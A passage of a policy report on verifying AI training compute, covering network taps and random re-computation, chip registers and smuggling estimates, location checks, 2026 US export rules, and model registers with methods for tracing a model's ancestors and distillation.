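Baker and colleagues looked for ways to combine these methods so that an agreement between rival governments would not depend on any single one. They interviewed 18 experts and divided the problem into two parts: checking that declared work is accurate and follows the rules, and checking that no large-scale work is missing from the declarations. Each of their six "layers" could in principle address both:

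- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, combined with repeating samples of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could set up the last three soonest. Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a false declaration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable this evidence is, and it could weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. An employee could report that a run was missing from the records, but might not know to within 30% how much compute it used.

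The technical layers need new equipment. Accurate results might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be unreliable until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated that compute accounting would take less than a year to develop, which is unusually short among the methods they reviewed. However, repeating declared jobs requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

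In a pilot of one of the components, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware. The pilot concerned the privacy of the evaluations, not the accuracy of a compute report.

### Network taps and random re-computation

The most detailed design for existing data centres comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that the two sides are rival governments and that neither trusts the other's chips. The system works as follows:

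1. Network taps copy all data entering or leaving a group of servers and calculate hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The developer stores the original data, with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. The developer must produce data that matches them, so it can't revise its records after learning which ones the verifier has chosen.
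4. Computers in a sealed room at the data centre repeat the selected jobs. Each side supplies a computer it trusts, and a third party supplies another.
5. If the computers agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Simple optical parts, such as fibres that split a beam of light, let each side see exactly what the other's devices send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind that could handle at least one 100-gigabit link, a typical connection at the edge of a data centre.

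Random sampling keeps the amount of repeated work small. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a problem if 1% of the records are false. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many jobs the data centre runs.

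In the 100,000-chip example, 3,000 successful checks would mean that probably no more than 0.1% of the declared work was false. If all jobs were the same size, that would be 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A 5% error in the data centre's estimated total is more than 50 times as large, so checking more of the declared work would barely improve the balance. Improving the estimate of the total would help more. The taps could help with this too, because Cankaya wants the declared jobs to account for practically all the data that leaves the servers.

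Small taps suit text generation better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' requests by itself, so the taps need to cover only its outside connection. Thousands of chips that train one model exchange far more data. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample its very fast internal connections, and engineers are still studying whether such sampling can be done at reasonable cost. This seriously limits compute accounting, since training makes up much of a model's total compute.

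Taps around the whole cluster would still be useful for a compute graph. They would record any model or dataset that entered from outside, and an inspector could compare its hash with those of known models and datasets. A match would be direct evidence of an ancestor, which power meters and chip-hours can't provide.

Cankaya thinks totals such as training FLOP are not enough to detect forbidden uses of AI, and therefore wants evidence of every run of a model. A record of embodied compute has a narrower purpose and could work with less, such as evidence for each job and the files it used.

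Cankaya's design requirements are that operators can install the system within weeks or months and that it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Engineers have demonstrated several components in laboratories, and stock exchanges and telephone networks already use network taps. But the draft reports no test of the complete system in a working data centre, and some parts do not yet exist, including a hardwired version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

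Cankaya proposes zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to the sealed room. In one published test, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. By the usual formula, that processing takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, or a third of a second at the speed and utilisation the European Commission assumes for the A100. The proof therefore took more than 2,000 times as long as the processing. Proving every computation would be impossible at that rate, but one A100 could complete a thousand such proofs in about nine days.

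### Repeatability, secrecy and storage

Repeating a job doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they work, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chips working in parallel may not always use the same order, and the small differences accumulate over a long training run. Inspectors can compare short stretches and allow for normal variation, or developers can record enough detail to reproduce the original order. According to Cankaya, the necessary details include the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the developer divided the work among chips. Cankaya has exactly reproduced text generation for a 4-billion-parameter model. Baker and colleagues expect exact repetition of text generation to take few resources. They note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

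Checking a declared job requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including model weights and training methods. A trusted cluster or a sealed room limits what the inspector learns, but both sides must trust its security, because the developer fears theft and the inspector fears a false result. More detailed results would help the inspector find the cause of a discrepancy but also reveal more of the developer's secrets.

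Customers' prompts and the model's answers take much less storage than checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the prompts and answers would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of generating those answers. A thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 2,000 TB, and repeating the training also requires other data from each point in the run.

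Privacy is a stronger reason not to store customers' data for long. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting it within days if the inspector finds no discrepancy, or letting large customers keep their own copies. Early deletion would leave less evidence for later liability claims. Inspectors would have to check a model's figures before the data was deleted, then preserve the verified total and hashes of the records behind it.

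The balance covers only the machines the inspector knows about. Chips at an undeclared site are missing from the estimated total and their work is missing from the declarations, so they don't change the remainder at the declared sites. To draw conclusions about a whole company or country, an inspector also needs a reliable list of its chips.

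## Registering the chips

A record of models would not include training runs on chips that inspectors don't know about. A chip register, which lists AI chips and their owners, would show inspectors where to look.

The register would have to be nearly complete. By the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, going by figures from Epoch AI. This unit expresses each AI chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. If the register missed 1% of that stock, the missing chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation, which is twice California's threshold for a frontier model. They would reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP in about five months.

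### Stocks and flows

Cullen O'Keefe's 2022 post on stock-and-flow accounting asked how regulators could know, at any moment, who has each numbered chip. The stock is what an owner holds, and the flows are the chips that arrive and leave:

chips held now = chips held before + chips acquired − chips sold − chips retired

Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 H100s, buys 30,000, sells 20,000 and scraps 2,000. It should end the year with 108,000. If inspectors count only 104,000, the 4,000 missing chips could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks.

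The company could hide the gap by claiming it had scrapped 6,000 chips, or by reporting a sale that never happened. A register therefore needs evidence that scrapped chips are really gone, and a report of each sale from both the buyer and the seller. Customs records already allow a somewhat similar check, because both countries record the trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch suggests smuggling, and a register with numbered entries could identify the chips and their buyers, which customs totals can't.

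O'Keefe's penalties would also apply to unauthorised transfers, but the post didn't specify which transfers should need permission. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk gave some of the practical details. Fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already marked the chips with unique numbers that were relatively hard to remove. A registry could store these numbers with each chip's owner, update the entry at every sale, and track damaged and retired chips. The article described a government agency as the most plausible body to run the registry, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it. Anyone with a large number of chips would also register training runs in advance, because a list of owners doesn't show whether 50,000 chips are being used for one model or for a thousand small projects.

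### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

The University of Cambridge summary of the 2024 report on computing power compares AI training with uranium enrichment. International rules on nuclear supplies focus on an input that must go through a long, difficult and expensive process, and the report's co-lead author Haydn Belfield argues that rules on compute could do the same.

The comparison holds well for production. Chips and enriched uranium both come from a small number of facilities, so a register can begin where they are made. Chips are easier to count because they are separate items, whereas nuclear inspectors have to weigh and sample material, and their measurements always have some error.

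The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for how chips are used. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, far below what a weapon needs, and inspectors can measure the difference. A developer can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without physically changing it. A government also has to possess fissile material to build a bomb, but a developer can train a model over the internet on chips in another country. A list of chips therefore gives only an upper limit on what their owners and customers could compute.

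### What outsiders can estimate

Without a register, researchers have to estimate the number of chips from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' figures and news stories to estimate that chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s had been sold by January 2026.

Dividing the chips among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the companies, then adjusts the result based on each company's equipment spending. *AI Chip Owners* reports the median of many simulations, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

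By this method, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For another dataset, described in *AI chips*, Epoch AI used customs records and found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

These estimates are accurate enough for following broad trends, but not for inspections. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the category "Other". The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. At 50% utilisation, that many chips could train about 16 models a year, each using as much compute as Aguirre's cap allows.

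The dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI mostly relies on the revenue that chip companies report when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can pass before the chips start work. The ownership estimates don't include locations either. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the more than 60 large data centres Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, though some were still under construction.

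### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling shows how many chips a government can lose track of even when it is looking for them. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips had as much compute as one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

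The figure is consistent with the median estimate of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which used two kinds of evidence. The first was court cases and news investigations, which reported about 157,000 chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The second was the market inside China, where Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the estimated number of chips each one sold.

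| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both kinds of evidence | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| H100-equivalents, from diversion reports | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| H100-equivalents, from the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |

The two methods give fairly similar estimates, though they rely on some of the same cases. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that reports had covered between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At the high end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, smuggled chips would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

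Epoch AI quotes press reports that a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Nvidia's checks of the company's sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. A register would have required the company to declare who received each chip or admit that it still held it.

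A register of legal owners would also have to identify who owns the companies it lists. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips through routes that included university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia. The report also examined who owned a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

### Checking where a chip is

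Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of a 2026 CSET report on location verification, or checking that a chip is where its owner claims. The report examined five approaches: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory-management software and automatic geolocation. CSET judged each on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether outsiders could verify the result. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, the ping-based check, met all four criteria.

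In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 900 km away. In optical fibre, where signals move at about two thirds of that speed, the limit is about 600 km. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be.

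The checks are cheap. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the policy research institute IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the checks did.

But a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The server also has to know which chip is replying. A printed serial number is not enough, because smugglers have duplicated serial numbers to deceive inspectors, according to Allen's written testimony to a US House committee. A secret key inside the chip is better, but someone with physical access might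 extract it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

CSET recommends ping-based checks as the main tool for finding smuggled chips, with inspections to follow up. For a compute record, inspections are more valuable than that ranking suggests, because inspectors can count chips that are switched off and collect evidence of what the running chips have been doing. Both methods depend on a register of chips. For example, a chip's failure to reply to a ping is suspicious only if somebody has a list of the chips that should have replied.

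Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### US law in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. It covers two export-control classes of high-performance AI chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The act is not yet law, but Congress has since been negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman (2026) wrote in mid-November, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that the final text was due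 in December.

The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism could be a hardware or software feature, or just a periodic audit at the customer's site. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because owners can prepare for an inspection they know is coming.

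One clause comes close to creating a chip register. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman criticises the clause for making this optional. The record would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill's text rules out requiring mechanisms that hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch. The government therefore could not use the Act to require chips that stop at a compute cap. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises the bill's attachment to the defence bill, arguing that this has limited debate.

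A second measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It is an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Chinese companies could not freely buy advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Owners also need a licence if they start providing such access later. Data centres that already provide it have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

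The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

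1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than those that train leading models.

The Act and the rule both serve export control, and neither requires anyone to record what the chips compute. Licence applications could show which Chinese companies rent capacity and where, but the agency would learn nothing from them about the models those companies trained. Enforcement is also uncertain. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the agency has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible.

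### Gaps that widen over time

A register is most accurate on the day a chip leaves the factory. Tavenner notes that a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If 2% of transfers go unrecorded, those four transfers would leave about 8% of chips with a wrong or outdated entry (1 − 0.98^4). Two later resales would raise that to 11%. Old chips can still do a lot of computation, so the register would need regular recounts as well as reports of sales.

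A register of chip owners would also reveal little about some of the most important developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. To cover these developers, the register would have to include rentals, which can change from hour to hour. Cloud companies already keep rental records for billing, so the simplest approach would be to have them report only large customers. But somebody would have to combine the reports to find the total for a customer that rents a moderate amount from each of several companies.

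Every register also needs a threshold below which chips don't have to be registered. The University of Cambridge summary recommends leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing, which would exempt people who buy a graphics card for games. Asterisk calculated in 2023 that 10,000 laptops running for about a month could in principle match the compute used to train GPT-3, although nobody could then have connected them well enough to do it. As ordinary chips get faster, a fixed threshold will bring more of them into the register. If regulators raise the threshold to keep the list manageable, they will leave out chips that would once have counted as powerful.

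American law has less influence over chips that other countries design and make. Chips that China designs, makes and uses at home cross no border, so foreign customs officers and licensing agencies never see them. These chips are still a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make more of their own chips, and the November rule strengthens that reason by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. An international register would need reports from Chinese factories, and export controls give China little reason to provide them.

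Estimates of the total have gaps as well. Epoch AI includes Huawei's chips but leaves out those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because the numbers are small. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold per quarter would grow about sixfold in two years, so a register that started two years late would have far more to catch up on.

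Training across several sites is harder to deal with, because a run could go unnoticed even if every chip were registered. Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 chips over five data centres. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month, but each site would account for only 2 × 10^25. If each site's operator described its share as a separate small project, an inspector examining one site at a time might not realise that all five were training the same model.

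Leading models can be trained across several large data centres. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, published in 2023, describes training the largest one this way. Earlier that year, Asterisk had considered it impossible to train a leading model on scattered computers, and expected a large loss of efficiency if it ever became possible. That may still be true of laptops. Sites can also exchange results less often, by each training its own copy of the model for a while and then averaging the changes. A 100-gigabit link can carry the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model in 160 seconds, so exchanging copies once an hour would keep it busy for less than 5% of the time.

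The November rule is an early attempt to deal with this. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. A chip register could use a similar test and record which sites are linked by fast connections. Inspectors would then know which sites to examine together, but they would still need the job records from all of them to show that the chips had trained a single model.

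## Registering the models and keeping the record accurate

Job records can show that a cluster trained one large model, but not who is responsible for that model or which earlier models contributed to it. A model register would hold that information. Several governments now collect parts of it, but none records the earlier models together with the compute that went into them.

### A design for national registers

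McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give a detailed proposal. Each country would run its own register, and a developer would have to file an entry before letting the public use a model, whether by download or online. The duty would cover any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens.
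- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running.
- Its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and either its data mainly concerned a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or tests show that it makes work in such a field easier.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to leave out every model released before 2024 and to catch the next generation.

Each entry would give the developer's legal name and contact details, a unique name for each version of the model, its release date, and whether the weights are open. Developers would report the number of parameters and the training compute, including later fine-tuning, to within 10%, and the number of training tokens to within 5%. They would also describe the architecture in general terms, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any safety tests.

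To limit the paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by 20%. A series of smaller increases could avoid this requirement, even though four successive increases of 19% double the compute (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0). But developers would also have to check their entries twice a year, which should reveal the change within six months.

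Only approved officials could read the full register. The public could check whether a model was in it, and businesses would have to check before using a model large enough to require registration. McKernon and colleagues propose fines tied to annual turnover, but they expect the loss of customers to be the main incentive to register.

The proposal has no field for ancestors. Its summary mentions the provenance of training data, which might reveal a teacher model, but the detailed recommendations leave out data sources at first because developers guard them closely. A compute graph would need several additions:

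| | Proposed register | Needed for a compute graph |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Public models above a threshold | Also private and smaller models that went into them |
| Identifier | A name for each version | A name plus a hash of the weights |
| Compute | One total per model | New compute for each step, kept separate from inherited compute |
| Ancestors | No field | A link to each one, showing whether it supplied weights, data or scores |
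| Updates | Twice a year | Whenever an ancestor's figure changes |

The first gap alone could defeat the purpose of registration. None of the models in the invented family would need an entry under the compute test. T's training used more than 10^26 FLOP, but its owner never released it. B and its descendants exceed that figure only if T's training compute counts toward their totals.

### How one wrong figure spreads

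Suppose all these models are in a register, but T's owner forgot a late stage of training and reported 140 units instead of 200. The mistake carries through to everything that depends on T:

| Model | Total with the mistake | Correct total | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| B | 200 | 260 | 23% |
| F1 | 202 | 262 | 23% |
| F2 | 203 | 263 | 23% |
| M | 205 | 265 | 23% |

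If a legal duty applied above 250 units, the correction would impose it on B, F1, F2 and M but not on T. The company that made the mistake would have little reason to fix it, and the companies that would gain new duties could not have known about it.

If each developer had filed only a total, all five entries would need correcting, and the makers of F1 might never have heard of T. A better register would store the new compute for each step once, along with the links, and calculate the totals from them. Officials would then need to change only one number. The register should also keep the old figures with their dates, so that nobody faces a penalty for relying on them in good faith.

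Links can be wrong too. If F2's developer downloaded B from a second web page and registered it under another name, the software would count B's 50 units twice and give M a total of 315. Comparing hashes would show that the two files were identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a compressed copy of B would look like a new model unless its developer declared the link.

Auditors should start with the largest ancestors. Even within the 10% tolerance that McKernon and colleagues propose, T's figure could be wrong by 20 units, which is more than the 15 units used to generate the synthetic text and fine-tune both models.

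### What governments collect now

Developers who notify the European Commission that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP report a single cumulative total, which doesn't show which ancestor models contributed to it. The Commission's separate template for public summaries of training data has entries for the models that a new model modifies and for those that generated its synthetic data, but not for those models' compute.

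New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 under its RAISE Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must register by 1 January 2027 if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must also publish a safety framework. All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must publish reports on them and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state registers companies rather than individual models, and neither account lists a model's ancestry among the required information.

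California's SB 53 does not require comparable registration. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. That evidence is about risks and does not identify the earlier models a model was built from.

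The 2023 US executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not require them to list a model's ancestors. McKernon and colleagues list reports for the most capable of these models on training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months of planned work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

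China announced a national register of algorithms in 2021 and expanded it with further rules in 2022 and 2023. Developers of certain systems, including ones that generate content, must give their name, the system's area of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, does not enforce ancestry records. Its field for a model's parent is optional, and the site does not verify what developers enter.

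Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Two thirds had a model card, the developer's page describing the model. Developers had declared 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models, and some chains of these links were nearly 40 generations long. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, also counted other kinds of link, such as compression and merging, and still found that developers had named a parent for fewer than 30% of models. Some of the rest have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

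Model cards often leave out a model's origins too. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier study of about 800,000 models, found that roughly 60% had no card or one with nothing useful about where the model came from. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the model's immediate parent, or about one model in five overall. Many named only the original base model.

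For a compute record, naming the base model is often good enough. If each generation of fine-tuning adds 1% of the base model's compute, leaving out three intermediate generations understates the total by only about 3%. But leaving out the base model would make F1 appear to embody 2 units instead of 262.

Information is also lost as models pass from one developer to another. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derived models had cards containing the standard wording that marks automatically generated text. In 15% of the parent-child links they examined, the child listed a different licence from its parent, often a more permissive one.

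Most Hugging Face users have no legal duty to document anything, so a register with fines and only a few hundred entries should have much better documentation. But those entries could depend on models from Hugging Face. Horwitz and colleagues found about 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, so one wrong compute figure for that model could affect thousands of compute totals.

### Finding a parent from the weights

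Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent, the model it was made from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built software that samples a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the software reads 100–300 MB instead of the full 15 GB. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their parents. The software identified the parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons.

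The software can also identify the parents of a merged model. If M is a mixture of F1 and F2, then its weights satisfy:

M − B ≈ α(F1 − B) + β(F2 − B)

The software finds the shares α and β that fit best. It subtracts B because F1 and F2 are so similar that they would otherwise be hard to tell apart. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. A compute record needs only the list of parents, since each ancestor counts in full whatever its share.

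These tests work better for checking a declared parent than for searching a whole website. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, and checking each against 37 base models would take about 107 million comparisons. Even if only one comparison in 10,000 gave a false match, the search would produce more than 10,000 false matches.

Even a strong resemblance between two models may not settle a dispute over whether one was built on the other. In 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 in one pattern in their weights, where unrelated models typically score 0.3–0.7. Huawei denied that it had built on Alibaba's model, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Qwen2.5-14B has 14.7 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training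 took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator of a register would have had to decide whether to add that amount to Pangu's total.

A determined developer can also disguise weights. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeat fingerprints once thought robust. These tests can't detect distillation, because the student model never uses the teacher's weights.

### Finding ancestors from outputs

Regulators often can't get a model's weights, but they may be able to measure the probability it assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to the training examples, and its descendants inherit much of that increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) used this pattern to rebuild 25 small family trees. The method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses on trees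 of seven models. That result required the fine-tuning examples themselves, and the method assumes that no models are missing or merged.

Recording the wrong parent within the right family tree would change a compute total little, since every model in the tree shares the same base. Missing models and merges are more serious. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles several ancestors at once by returning a set of related models that should include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. Its tests covered 455 models from Hugging Face. Results for image generators are weaker so far. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), the distance between two models' fingerprints correlated at only 0.46 with their distance in the known family tree.

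For distillation, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a student with an earlier version of itself:

score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on the same text

A high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's text. The researchers score every candidate teacher and choose the one with the highest score. In their main test, they identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven real models.

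Deciding whether a model had any of the candidate teachers was much harder. A cut-off score that was right in 85.5% of controlled cases was right in only 53.6% of real ones, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when the researchers set the cut-off using other students of the same teacher, but it was 60.5% in controlled tests with a teacher they had not used to set it. The method also failed completely when they had only R1's final answers and not its written reasoning, which is hidden in many commercial models.

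Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of its answers. A regulator therefore can't tell from a match whether the teacher supplied a handful of examples or most of the training data. The difference doesn't matter under a strict causal rule, but a regulator that wanted to ignore trivial contributions would still need the developer's records.

The teacher model's owner can help detect whether another model was trained on the teacher's outputs. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, used logs of the questions a suspected copier had sent to the teacher. They fine-tuned 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary answers, then checked which group the suspect model resembled. The test made no errors in one small setup, but fine-tuning the comparison models would be expensive at frontier scale.

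An owner can also plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the teacher's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector found the pattern in 79–81% of texts written by students of a marked teacher, compared with 1.3–1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. An inspector who tested ten texts from each kind of student would expect about eight detections for the marked teacher's student and probably none for the unmarked teacher's. The watermark helps only if the owner added it before anyone trained on the text.

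### Epoch AI's unofficial record

Epoch AI publishes a database of thousands of AI models, with estimates of training compute for many of them. It is the closest existing substitute for an official record, and McKernon and colleagues used it to choose their thresholds. Epoch AI's researchers work from published parameter counts, token counts and hardware details, and make rougher estimates where developers disclose little.

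They attach a confidence label to each entry. "Confident" means they expect the figures to be accurate to within a factor of about 3, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of about 30. These margins are fine for studying growth over many years, but much too wide for legal thresholds. If a model has a "likely" estimate of 10^26 FLOP, its actual compute could be anywhere from the EU's threshold for systemic risk to Aguirre's proposed cap.

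The database lists the base model of many fine-tuned models, but not the teacher models that generated synthetic data. If T's 200 units were a "likely" estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, and M's total anywhere from 85 to 2,065. A government could still use the database to find models missing from its own register and to fill in provisional figures for old models.

### Filling the gaps

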